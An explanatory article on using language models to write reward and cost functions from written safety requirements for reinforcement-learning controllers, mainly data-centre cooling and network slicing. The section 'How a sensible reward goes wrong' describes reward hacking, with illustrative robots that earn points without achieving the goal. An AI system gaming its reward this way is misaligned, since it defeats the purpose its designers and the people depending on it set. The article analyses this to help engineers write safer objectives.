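# Using language models to turn written safety requirements into reward functions for reinforcement-learning controllers

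## Background: controllers that learn from a reward, and who writes the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make a series of decisions. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and over many repetitions comes to favour the actions that bring the highest total score. Engineers use this method where hand-written rules work poorly, such as making a robot walk or running a data centre's cooling plant. A piece of code called the reward function computes the score. The program learns to meet a safety requirement only if the reward function, or a constraint used alongside it, expresses that requirement as arithmetic.

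Safety requirements usually start as sentences in contracts and operating manuals, and until recently a specialist had to turn each one into a formula by hand. Since 2023, researchers have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do part of this work by turning the sentences into code.

### A server room as a decision problem

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained to run the units that blow cold air into the server rooms of a large commercial data centre. The paper reports that cooling uses around 30 to 40 percent of a typical data centre's energy. Every two to five minutes, the controller receives about 80 readings, including the temperatures in the aisles between the racks, the air and water temperatures at each cooling unit and the power that the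 servers draw. These readings are the *state*. The controller responds with an *action*, which is a fan speed and a valve opening for each unit, or 22 numbers for a room with 11 units. The room warms or cools, new readings arrive, and the cycle repeats. The recorded sequence of states and actions from one run is a *trajectory*. The rule that maps a state to an action, usually a neural network, is the *policy*, also called the controller.

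At each step the reward function returns one number. Zhan and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. It starts from a constant and subtracts the cube of each fan's speed (a fan's power grows with the cube of its speed), each valve opening, and two penalties for heat. One of these penalties is for the cold aisles, from which the servers draw their air. For a cold-aisle sensor that reads T degrees against a threshold ρ, it is ln(1 + e^(T−ρ)). This is less than 0.01 at five degrees below the threshold and 0.69 at the threshold, and well above the threshold it rises by about one per degree. The designers have to choose four coefficients that set how much each term counts. With the values they chose, the controller saved 14 to 21 percent of the cooling energy in 2,000 hours of experiments at the live site, without a safety violation.

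A controller that considered only the next reward would do badly, because a room takes time to heat up and cool down. Each change to a cooling set-point spends energy at once and also settles whether the temperature stays within its band over the following steps, as *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) points out. Training therefore aims at the *discounted return*:

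$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, π is the policy, and the expectation averages over the trajectories the policy produces. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With five-minute steps and γ at 0.99, a reward one hour away has 89 percent of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward one day away has about 6 percent.

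Learning by trial and error in a working server room would be too risky, so Zhan and colleagues trained on logs of past operation. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes the other common approach, a physics-based simulator where the learning program can try actions and see the predicted temperatures and energy use. Meta then let the trained policy set the airflow at one of its data-centre regions, where fan energy fell by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent on average.

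### What the operator has promised

The people responsible for such a room usually think in terms of service-level agreements (SLAs), in which a provider promises to keep some measured quantity within bounds, rather than coefficients. Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model* (2026), a law firm's note on contracts for rented data-centre space, lists uptime, power availability, cooling standards and response times among the things an SLA may define, along with the remedies for a breach. In a contract reproduced in Marketplace Portal's *Colocation Service Availability Metric*, the provider promises reasonable efforts to keep the average temperature between 18 and 27 °C, counting only readings from cold aisles it designates. The operator Element Critical uses the same range in a clause in Law Insider's *Environmental Envelope Sample Clauses*. If conditions leave that range, the customer gets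 back 3 percent of the monthly charge for the affected service, and more the longer the breach lasts.

Agreements like these typically fix a level of performance and leave the method open, as Mission Critical Magazine's *Service Level Agreements (SLAs)* notes. That suits both parties, since the tenant does not need to know about fans and the operator can replace them. Requirements also stay in words because much of what experts know about safe operation does not exist as formulas. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane put a learned controller in charge of the chillers at two large facilities. The facility managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a rule, but they found it very hard to list all the rules beforehand in a form that a program could use.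 The team ended up with 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on the sensor readings, and the action constraints sometimes combined to leave no permissible action.

Even a simple rule can be hard to read once it is written as mathematics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water", for a program that moves about a grid. The mathematical version multiplies, at each time step, an indicator for standing in lava by an indicator for never having stood in water before, and requires the products to sum to zero. Far fewer people can write that formula, or notice a mistake in it, than can write the sentence.

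### Reward, cost and budget

One way to express a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward, as Zhan and colleagues did. Another is to keep the limit apart, in a *cost function*: separate code that scores how far, or simply whether, a step breaks the requirement. The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In the notation of Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the task is to find the policy that solves

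$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where J_C is the expected total cost, with the same discounting as the return, and d is the budget. A problem can have several cost functions, each with its own budget.

In the server room, the cost could be 1 for every five-minute step in which a cold aisle is above 27 °C and 0 otherwise. If we ignore discounting and add up the cost over a day of 288 steps, a budget of 2 allows an average of ten minutes a day above the limit. A controller that keeps the room within the limit for 29 days and lets it overheat for five hours on the thirtieth incurs a cost of 60 over 30 days, or 2 a day. It satisfies the constraint, though the tenant may not find five hours of overheating acceptable.

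Luo and colleagues also kept the limits separate from the reward. Their reward was the negative of the energy used in five minutes, and they imposed the managers' limits as constraints on what the controller could do. They did this partly because they found it very hard to get anyone to name a penalty for exceeding a limit. A manager can say that the water must not rise above a certain temperature, but can't readily say how many kilowatt-hours a degree of excess is worth.

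### How a sensible reward goes wrong

Suppose an engineer does name a figure. The reward for the server room is now minus the cooling power in kilowatts, minus 10 for every degree above 27 °C. It includes both things that matter, with the right signs. But on a hot afternoon, holding the room at 27 °C takes 30 kilowatts more than letting it settle at 29 °C. The extra cooling loses 30 points and the two extra degrees lose only 20, so the best policy under this reward leaves the servers at 29 °C until evening. The training worked perfectly, but the engineer 	chose the penalty per degree without knowing how much power cooling would take on a hot afternoon.

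Rewards of this form are common in research. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) trains a controller for a simulated data centre on a weighted sum of power use and how far each zone's temperature falls outside 20 to 26 °C, each divided by a normalising constant. With the paper's weights, a temperature deviation equal to its constant lowers the reward as much as using half a percent of maximum power. How lenient that is depends on how many degrees the constant represents, so nobody can judge the safety of such a reward from its form alone.

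A much larger penalty, the obvious remedy, can destabilise training and lead to degenerate behaviour. Yang and colleagues mention agents that stop moving entirely. In a server room, the equivalent would presumably be fans that run at full speed all year.

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A bad exchange rate is a mild case. A worse one would arise if the penalty used the average of all the sensors, because the controller could then overcool the aisles that take little energy to cool and let one rack overheat. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) give the examples of warehouse robots that earn points by picking up and dropping the same screw, and a robot that collects its reward for grasping by touching objects without lifting them. These are illustrations, not reports of incidents. In each case, the reward measures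 something that normally accompanies the goal, and training finds a way to earn the reward without achieving the goal.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 percent of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89 percent said the results were sub-optimal. For cooling, the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes sensitivity to reward design as a documented but unresolved problem.

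### From interpreting constraints to writing objectives

The first attempts to let people state limits in plain language used neural networks to interpret the text, without translating it into formulas. Yang and colleagues collected more than 3,000 written constraints from paid online workers, for grid worlds and a simulated robot. The constraints capped visits to a dangerous area, set a minimum distance from an object, or made an area forbidden only after a certain event. A neural network learned to turn each text into a map of forbidden squares and a number of permitted violations, and the policy received both as input. This method earned up to 11 times as much reward as those they compared it with, though they judged their benchmark far from solved. Because the network learned English only from the training constraints, it was limited to fairly similar wordings. A successor, *Safe Reinforcement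 Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), replaced that network with language models pre-trained on general text. Its method compares numerical representations of the constraint and of a description of the situation, and counts a violation when the two are similar enough.

Meanwhile, language models had become good enough to judge behaviour directly. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, an OpenAI model, as the reward function. During training, GPT-3 received a description of the task, the user's objective in words or examples, and a text account of what the learning program had just done. It was then asked whether the behaviour met the objective, and the program received a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. In bargaining games and a negotiation task, the resulting programs followed the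 user's objective on average 35 percent more accurately than the baselines. The method is flexible, but it needs answers from the model throughout training. For the simpler games, the team had to query GPT-3 in batches and store the replies because it could not afford to ask each time. Engineers also cannot inspect the standard the model applies when it answers yes.

Code solves both problems, and within months several groups had moved to it. In June 2023, *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) used a model to set the parameters of a robot's reward, but not to write the reward function itself. By September, *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had used GPT-4 to write the whole function from a stated goal and a description of the environment. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, robots trained with this code did about as well as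 or better than those trained with expert-written rewards. In October, *Eureka* used GPT-4 to write reward code and revise it based on training results. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated robot tasks.

That figure made the approach famous, but it is easy to misread because *Eureka* ranked its candidate rewards by a task score that came with each benchmark, such as whether the hand had turned the cup. A safety requirement has no such score until somebody writes one. The same group ran into a version of this problem when it moved to real robots. A simulated robot can often raise its score by over-exerting its motors, so a search guided by the score alone favours rewards that contain no safety terms. *DrEureka* (2024), by Ma, Liang and colleagues, addressed this by adding safety instructions to the language model's prompt.

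In *E²CFD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) use a language model to design cost functions for safe reinforcement learning, which they describe as the first such use. *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write rewards for cooling controllers in data centres whose tenants keep changing their service-level agreements.

Some researchers have instead tried letting the language model run an industrial plant, sending it sensor readings every few minutes and carrying out whatever it recommends. Li and colleagues object that a single hallucinated recommendation could cause an outage. Calling a model is also slow. Su and colleagues put one call to GPT-4 at one to ten seconds, against microseconds for a simple reward function. Turning a written requirement into a reward uses the model only at the design stage. The model can still hallucinate there and produce a reward that looks plausible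 but is unsafe. However, the reward is code, so engineers can read it, test it in a simulator and discard it before any controller trained on it runs the real plant.

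## Making the written requirement precise enough to translate

Engineers can check reward code only if they know what it should compute, and a written requirement rarely specifies this. Even "Keep the server inlet at or below 27 °C", which gives a place, a number and a unit, leaves open at least six things that the code has to fix: the sensor, the threshold, the time window, how much worse a large excess is than a small one, how safety ranks against energy, and whether the limit applies to the average or to every step. If the operator does not specify them, the language model will have to fill them in with assumptions.

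### What the sentence leaves open

Inlet temperature can vary within a single rack. Where cold air rises through the floor, servers at the top usually draw in warmer air than those at the bottom. Herrlin (2020), in *Thermal Guidelines and Temperature Measurements in Data Centers*, simulated a row of racks with a sensor at each of 144 inlets and tested how well 18 sensors could approximate the full set. The comparison used the Rack Cooling Index, which is 100 percent when no inlet exceeds the recommended maximum and should be at least 90 percent in a well-designed room. With a shallow layer of hot air at the top of the racks, the index was 95.1 percent with all 144 sensors and 93.3 percent with 18 spread evenly over the height of the racks. With 18 at the top, middle and bottom servers, it was 84.9 percent, because this layout gave the hot air too much weight. The same conditions therefore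 met or missed the 90 percent threshold depending on where the sensors were placed. The evenly spread sensors still understated the peak temperature, reading at most 30 °C when the hottest inlet was at nearly 32 °C.

Sensor readings can also be inaccurate. The US ENERGY STAR specification for servers requires inlet temperature readings to be accurate to within 2 °C, which Herrlin considers surprisingly loose. When a server that meets this specification reports 27.5 °C, the air may be anywhere from 25.5 °C to 29.5 °C.

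The number 27 comes from ASHRAE, an American society of heating and cooling engineers, whose guidelines contain two ranges. Most readings should lie within the recommended range of 18 to 27 °C, and all should lie within the allowable range, which is 15 to 32 °C for tightly controlled rooms. "At or below 27 °C" takes its number from the recommended range but, like the allowable range, permits no exceptions. In a letter to a European Commission official, ASHRAE (2025) cited two large operators that had gone higher, Facebook at 29.4 °C and Microsoft at 35 °C in Dublin. It advised against a blanket increase but accepts a higher limit where an operator has studied the site. So 27 °C may be a firm promise to a tenant or only the operator's usual practice, and a model cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

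The time window matters as much as the number. A limit could apply to each reading, a five-minute average or a monthly average, with or without a grace period after conditions change. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) simulated a heat pump in a house whose temperature band narrows when the family is at home. They measured violations in kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour. A conventional controller accumulated 59.1 kelvin-hours in an average two-week test, 29.3 of them within two hours of a change in the band. A two-hour grace period would have roughly halved the recorded violation without changing the controller's behaviour. Requirements about the order of events, such as raising the fan speed before a heavy job starts, need more care, and engineers sometimes write them in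 temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time.

A requirement to save energy must specify which equipment's energy counts. A data-centre operator can save up to 4 percent of cooling costs for each degree of warmer inlet air, according to ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use*, so each degree of safety margin below the limit costs money. But above about 25 °C the servers' own fans may speed up, and Herrlin warns that they sometimes use more energy than the cooling plant saves. The requirement must also specify how strictly safety takes priority. In the heat-pump study, avoiding one more kelvin-hour of violation took roughly a hundred times as much energy at the strict end of the range as at the lenient end. The energy needed to follow "safety first, then energy" therefore depends heavily on how strictly the code applies it.

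### Ten readings from two runs

Suppose two controllers each produce a run of ten temperature readings. Run A stays at 27.5 °C throughout. Run B is at 26 °C nine times and at 31 °C once.

| Measure | Run A | Run B | Better run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings above 27 °C | 10 | 1 | B |
| Total excess over 27 °C, in degrees | 5.0 | 4.0 | B |
| Worst excess, in degrees | 0.5 | 4.0 | A |
| Mean temperature, in °C | 27.5 | 26.5 | B |

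If the promise covers the average, only run B keeps it. If it covers every reading, both runs break it, and which run is worse depends on the measure. Li and colleagues score their cooling controllers by a violation cost, the average distance outside the agreed band, with readings inside the band counting as zero. Run A scores 0.5 °C and run B 0.4 °C, so run A is worse. Squaring each excess before adding, a common way to penalise large errors more heavily, gives 2.5 for run A and 16 for run B, which makes run B worse. Any exponent above about 1.11 also ranks run B as worse.

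Run B is better under ASHRAE's two ranges because most of its readings are in the recommended range and none are above 32 °C, while run A never enters the recommended range. But if the sensors may be off by 2 °C, the single reading of 31 °C is the only certain violation in either run. The right choice depends on how heat affects the equipment. Run B is the dangerous one if servers shut down at 30 °C, but run A may be if the concern is wear from long exposure. The operator can find out which applies, but a model cannot infer it from the sentence.

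Comparisons of trained controllers also depend on how violations are measured. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two methods, A-Lag and Safe AD, on simulated robots that have a cost budget for each episode. On a four-legged robot, A-Lag exceeded the budget in 18 percent of episodes and Safe AD in 36 percent. But the average excess over all episodes was about 2.2 for both, because A-Lag exceeded the budget by about 12 when it failed and Safe AD by about 6. On another robot, A-Lag had the lower mean cost but exceeded the budget more often.

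### Three strengths of requirement

Once the cost of a single step is settled, the operator still has to choose how strictly the controller must limit it. Wang and colleagues distinguish three strengths. The weakest is the budget of a constrained Markov decision process, J_C(π) ≤ d. A zero-cost requirement allows no violation, so the expected total cost must vanish:

$$J_C(\pi) = 0$$

The strictest kind must hold *almost surely*, which means with probability one:

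$$\Pr\left(z_t \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } t\right) = 1$$

Here z_t stays at or above zero as long as the run's accumulated cost is within the limit. Unlike a budget, which limits the average cost over many runs, an almost-sure requirement limits the cost of each run.

A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the difference. Going left earns one point and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. If average damage may not exceed five, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Its damage averages five, but about a third of its runs exceed five and one in six does no damage. If the limit must hold almost surely, the best policy goes left five times and then right, in every run. Both policies also earn five points on average, so an engineer could not tell them apart from the averages alone.

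When the limit is zero, the zero-cost and almost-sure requirements are equivalent in theory. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if a run has zero cost with probability 1, as He, Zhao and Liu note in *AutoCost* (2023).

A limit on the probability of any violation falls between a budget and "never". It is one of seven formulations that Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The probability that a run contains a violation can't be larger than the expected number of violations in it, so a budget of 0.01 violating steps a day guarantees that at most one day in a hundred has any. The reverse does not hold, because a controller that overheats the room for five hours on one day in a hundred meets the limit on probability but averages 0.6 violating steps a day, if each step is five minutes. *Towards Probabilistically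 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that a suitable cost function can imply a limit on probability, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

### Why a budget of zero can still permit violations

Setting the limit d to zero in a method built for budgets may not eliminate violations. He et al. tried this on a simulated robot with two standard methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost fell to 0.5, but with a limit of zero, it settled above zero for both methods. They then tried negative limits. CPO had no violations at a limit of −1 but performed the task much worse, and PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had at zero.

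In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) tested ten established methods with the violation limit set to zero. On a task in which a robot must reach a goal among hazards, the methods avoided violations in 15 to 88 percent of episodes, and the one that reached 88 percent had a negative task reward. Their own method, designed to allow no violations, avoided them in 68 percent of episodes and earned a positive reward. Results were better on easier tasks. On one with only a speed limit, CPO avoided violations in every episode and still earned a good reward.

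One cause is that many of these methods enforce the budget by multiplying the cost by a weight (a Lagrange multiplier) that rises while the estimated cost is over budget and falls while it is under. Costs are never negative, so they can't be under a budget of zero, and the weight never falls. If it starts too low, the controller may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it starts too high, the controller may stay overcautious permanently. A budget of zero also weakens the mathematical guarantees. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the standard assumption that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget (the Slater condition), which is impossible when the budget is zero.

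In the heat-pump study, a budget of zero was also impossible to meet, because a run could begin outside the temperature band and the house had no cooling. In all ten training runs, the weight climbed to the cap of 100 that Liebeskind and colleagues had set, and the two methods still left 7.49 and 12.65 kelvin-hours of violation on average. A positive budget would have let the weight settle, but they point out that it would be a different specification. An engineer who raises the budget to make training converge is therefore changing the requirement, perhaps without telling anyone.

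Rare violations also provide little training signal. If a controller breaks the limit once in 10,000 steps, a batch of 20,000 steps, the size Wagner and colleagues used, contains two violations on average. About one batch in seven contains none, so it gives no evidence that the controller needs correcting. Wagner and colleagues recommend pairing even their own method with safeguards that operate once the controller is in use.

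### Intent contracts

Engineers of mobile networks face a similar translation problem in *network slicing*, where an operator divides one physical network into several virtual ones, each with its own level of service. *Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN* (Bimo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the operator ask for a change in plain words, such as a 20 percent cut in one slice's download throughput. A language model fills in an *intent contract* instead of carrying out the request itself. The contract is a fixed schema with mandatory fields for the cell and slice, the expected effect, the target value, the control mechanism and the relation to existing policies. A second language model compares the entries with the conversation and sends mistakes back for correction.

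Deterministic code then checks the contract against the schema, converts the percentage into an absolute target (18 megabits per second, down from about 22) and uses records of the cell's past performance to check whether the network can reach it. Only a request that passes these checks changes the network. *ORION* (2026), a similar system, uses code to check mandatory fields, data types, bounds and units before it builds a policy.

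Bimo and colleagues tested their contract system on 500 requests and compared it with a single model whose output went straight to the network. The contract system translated 499 requests correctly, and the single model 484. Some of the single model's 16 errors were malformed outputs, which a schema check would stop. Others were valid policies that did not match the operator's request, which a schema check would miss. Only the second language model compares the contract with what the operator meant, so it is presumably the part that catches these errors, though it can also misinterpret a sentence.

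For the server room, validating code could reject a contract that lacks a time window, sets a limit of 270 °C or gives a temperature in the wrong unit. It would accept "monthly average" from an operator who meant every five-minute reading, because both are legitimate entries. In *ORION*, an optional field that the request does not mention stays empty until the code fills in a default, so the contract can end up with a value that nobody chose. Two valid contracts can also conflict. In one of Bimo and colleagues' tests, the operator requested a cut on one slice with a time of ten minutes, and two minutes later requested a cut on another. The new policy replaced the old one, though the operator hadn't specified in either request whether the earlier cut should continue.

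### A template to fill in before prompting

Making every field mandatory removes unstated defaults. The operator can also add a case with a known answer to catch a cost function that is well formed but based on a misreading of the requirement. Anyone can then run the generated function on that case and compare the results. The entries on the right are examples for a server room, which the operator would replace with their own.

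| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity and sensors | Inlet air temperature, taken from the hottest sensor on the rack fronts, with some sensors near the top |
| Sensor error | Within 0.5 °C; use readings without correction |
| Limits | 27 °C preferred maximum, 32 °C absolute maximum, no minimum |
| Time window | Every five-minute reading counts, with no grace period after a change in load |
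| Severity | Square of each excess over 27 °C, added up over the day |
| Strength | Above 27 °C: a total of at most 4 on every single day. Above 32 °C: never |
| Rank against energy | Save total energy, including the servers' fans, only within these limits |
| If the limits are out of reach | Run full cooling and alert the duty engineer |
| If requirements conflict | The stricter limit applies until the operator decides |
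| Known answers | On a day otherwise below 27 °C, ten readings at 27.5 °C are acceptable (total 2.5) and one at 31 °C is not (total 16) |

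## Choosing the form of the objective: penalty, separate cost, formal rule or learned cost

An operator who has filled in the template still has to choose the form of the objective. The language model can write a penalty inside the reward, a separate cost function, or a formal rule that other software turns into a signal. A fourth option replaces the code with a neural network that scores behaviour against the requirement. The choice affects who decides how heavily to weigh a broken limit, and which mistakes are likely.

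### A penalty inside the reward

A penalty needs nothing beyond an ordinary reward function, so every standard training method accepts it. Engineers have also written many such rewards for service-level agreements, which a model could copy. Shaikh, Reali and Femminella (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, trained a controller for serverless computing, where a provider runs copies of a small program and adds or removes copies as requests arrive. The promise concerns latency, the time a request takes. Each minute the controller receives

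$$R = 0.55\,R_{\text{latency}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{CPU}} + 0.12\,R_{\text{success}} + 0.08\,R_{\text{stability}}$$

The last three terms reward processor use close to a target, successful requests and a steady number of copies. The latency term has a target of 20 ms and a hard limit of 50 ms:

$$R_{\text{latency}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \ell \le 20 \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{50-\ell}{30} & 20 < \ell \le 50 \\ \max\left(-1,\; -0.5\,\dfrac{\ell-50}{0.1}\right) & \ell > 50 \end{cases}$$

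The score falls from 1 to 0.5 between the two thresholds, drops to 0 just past the limit and then falls to −1. The formula gives no unit for the 0.1. The term reaches −1 at 250 ms if latency is in seconds, and at 50.2 ms if it is in milliseconds. A model that copies the formula has to use one unit or the other. With either unit, the latency term penalises a ten-second delay no more than a 250 ms delay.

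Shaikh and colleagues chose the weights by trial and error. Crossing the 50 ms limit brings a penalty of at least 0.55 × 0.5, or 0.275. The processor term is worth at most 0.25, so within a single minute the controller cannot gain by exceeding the limit to save processor time. The stability term has the smallest weight but no upper bound. Its penalty is 0.5 per copy for any change of more than two copies, or 0.04 after weighting, so adding seven copies at once brings a penalty of 0.28. A controller optimized only one minute ahead would therefore score slightly higher by letting latency go just over the limit than by adding the copies. Training does take later minutes into account, which may be enough to prevent this.

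To test the weights, the team changed each by up to 50 percent, and their controller still ranked first in all 81 combinations. But they only rescored runs of controllers they had already trained, and training again with other weights could produce different behaviour. Performance also depended heavily on training. The team's controller kept average latency within 50 ms for 98.8 percent of the run, while one with a simpler neural network, trained on the same reward, did so for 49.6 percent.

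Other designs replace the steps with smooth curves. For network slicing, Lotfi, Rajoli and Afghah (2025), in *Prompt-Tuned LLM-Augmented DRL for Dynamic O-RAN Network Slicing*, score each slice with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve centred on the promised level:

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (Q-q)/q}}$$

Here Q is the measured quality of service, q is the promised level and α sets the steepness. If α is 10, a slice scores 0.50 at the promised level, 0.73 at 10 percent above it and 0.27 at 10 percent below. A second penalty applies only to slices that fall short by more than a chosen margin, and grows exponentially with the shortfall.

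Suppose three slices are exactly at their promised levels, for a total of 1.5. If the controller moves capacity so that one falls 10 percent short and the other two rise 10 percent above, the total increases to 1.73. With a margin of 15 percent, the exponential penalty does not apply, so the controller is rewarded for breaking one customer's agreement to give two others more than they asked for. As soon as the shortfall exceeds the margin, the penalty is greater than 1. The other two slices can gain at most 0.5 each, so a severe violation lowers the total.

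The sigmoid also gives higher values a higher reward, which suits throughput but would reward delay if applied directly to latency. *ORAN-GUIDE* (Lotfi, Rajoli and Afghah, 2025), by the same team, first inverts latency against a reference value. It also passes each slice's score through a second curve, so a slice with almost no service still receives at least 0.5 before the exponential penalty. A language model could easily reproduce either detail wrongly, since the code would still run without errors. In both papers, people wrote the reward, and the language model only summarised the network's state for the controller.

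All these rewards fix the penalty for a violation before training. If breaking the limit gains the controller 3 units of reward, the penalty must be more than 3 to deter it. The gain varies with conditions, as in the earlier example of the server room on a hot afternoon, so a language model that writes the penalty has to estimate the largest gain before anyone has trained a controller to measure it.

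A fixed penalty is the right form when the agreement sets a price for violations, but most safety limits have no such price. If a contract requires the operator to refund a fixed sum for each hour outside the temperature range, and the operator is willing to pay it, the penalty is the refund, in the same currency as the energy bill.

### A separate cost with a budget

The alternative is for the model to write only the cost function, while the operator sets the budget and training finds the weight. The usual method starts from the *Lagrangian*, which combines the return J and the expected cost J_C in one expression. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard form:

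$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

While the multiplier λ stays fixed, this is the same as a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. The difference is that λ changes during training. After each round, the algorithm estimates the current cost and adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha_\lambda\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\big)$$

Suppose the budget is 2 violating steps a day, the step size α_λ is 0.1 and the multiplier starts at 1. If the controller currently averages 5 violating steps a day, the update gives 1 + 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 1.3. Suppose again that each violation gains 3 units of reward. That is still more than the 1.3 it loses, so the controller keeps averaging 5 violating steps a day and the multiplier keeps rising by 0.3 a round. The seventh update brings it to 3.1, and a violation then loses more reward than it gains. The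 designer doesn't need to know the gain in advance, because if it had been 5, the multiplier would have kept rising until it passed 5.

The operator therefore specifies an easily understood limit, ten minutes a day, instead of deciding how much reward a violation should subtract. Each promise can have its own cost, budget and multiplier, so good performance on one does not offset failure on another. When a tenant negotiates a new allowance, the operator changes the budget and retrains the controller without changing the code.

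The same example shows a weakness, because the multiplier never settles. At 3.1 the controller stops violating the limit, so its cost is 0 and the next update lowers the multiplier to 2.9. The gain from violating the limit then exceeds the penalty again, and the cost returns to 5. In the long run the controller violates the limit in two rounds out of five, so its average cost is 2, but no single round produces a controller with a cost of 2. If training ends in a round with violations, the operator gets the controller with a cost of 5. Neural networks change more gradually, so the swings are usually smaller, but the final controller still needs its own test. Zhang and colleagues prove a convergence result for their version of the method, but their bound for the constraint includes a term as large as the worst possible overrun, so the proof does not show that the controller meets its budget.

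A model can also write a correct cost function that doesn't fit the budget. Suppose the operator wants to allow two violating steps a day, but the code returns the square of each excess over 27 °C. A single reading at 31 °C then adds 16 and exceeds the budget of 2, while ten hours at 27.1 °C add only 1.2 and stay within it. Discounting can cause a similar mismatch. Two violating steps in a day of 288 average 0.007 per step, which gives a discounted total of about 0.7 when γ is 0.99. An engineer who sets the discounted budget to 2 therefore allows almost six violating steps a day.

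Even when the units agree, the budget limits only an average over many runs, and a budget of zero may not eliminate violations. However, the cost function is short. For "at most ten minutes a day above 27 °C", it is a single comparison, which an engineer can check against the known answers in the template in a few minutes.

### A formal rule that software compiles into a signal

Some requirements depend on what happened earlier. To judge whether the fans sped up before a heavy job started, a cost function needs more than the current readings, because both orders of events end with fast fans and a running job. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such rules. It combines true-or-false facts about the current state with operators such as G (always), F (eventually) and U (until). A first attempt at the fan rule might be

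$$\neg\,\text{job} \;\mathcal{U}\; \text{fans}$$

which means that no heavy job starts until the fans are up. Standard software turns a formula like this into an *automaton*, a small machine with a fixed set of states. This one starts in "waiting". If the fans speed up, it moves to "ready", and if a job starts first, it moves to "broken". The automaton's current state supplies the memory that the sensor readings lack.

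This formula is wrong, though, because the standard "until" also requires the second event to happen eventually, so the fans would have to speed up even on a day with no heavy job. The correct formula adds an alternative for days when no job starts. Formal logic removes ambiguity, but a formula can still express the wrong rule. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example from driving, a formula that requires every entry to an intersection to be *eventually* followed by a green light. A car that enters on red satisfies this formula once the light turns green.

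Their method, PPO-LTL, feeds such rules into the Lagrangian method described above. PPO is a common training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the controller. At every step, code labels the state with facts such as "collision" or "in the blue zone", and the automaton for each rule uses these labels to move to its next state. If the move breaks the rule, a monitor issues a cost whose size an engineer set in advance. The algorithm adds up the costs and adjusts the multipliers. The controller also receives the automaton's state as an input, so it can act on what has already happened.

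In the CARLA driving simulator, with three training runs per method, PPO-LTL had a collision rate of 0.143 under a strict cost limit of 0.02, against 0.262 for plain PPO and 0.233 for the Lagrangian method without temporal rules. But each of these rates varied by roughly 0.1 between runs, so the ranges overlap. PPO-LTL's collision rate also changed erratically with the cost limit, rising to 0.273 at 0.05 and falling to 0.170 at 0.1. With a looser limit, the car completed 24 percent of its route on average, against about 1 percent for plain PPO. However, a variant that penalised only collisions and had no temporal rules completed 27 percent with a collision rate of 0.193, although its runs differed widely. In a second test, a robot moved among coloured zones under rules such as avoiding blue until it had reached green, and PPO-LTL hit the walls about as often as plain PPO did. These experiments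 show that the method runs, and with little extra computation, but they are weak evidence that temporal rules make a controller safer.

People wrote the rules for PPO-LTL. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model can write rules in the form of a *reward machine*, an automaton that gives a reward when it moves from one state to another. The model received plain descriptions of 12 tasks in three simulated environments. One task was to pick up the red, blue and green balls in that order, but never a box. The model listed the facts the tasks depend on and then built a machine for each task. In 114 of 120 attempts, the machine gave the same rewards as an expert's for every possible sequence of facts. The other six machines were malformed, so a simple format check would have caught them. When the model started from the experts' list of facts, it succeeded in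 all 120 attempts.

The success rate is high, but the descriptions were short and unambiguous, unlike many sentences in a contract. The study also trained its controllers using the experts' machines, so it did not test the whole process from sentence to trained controller.

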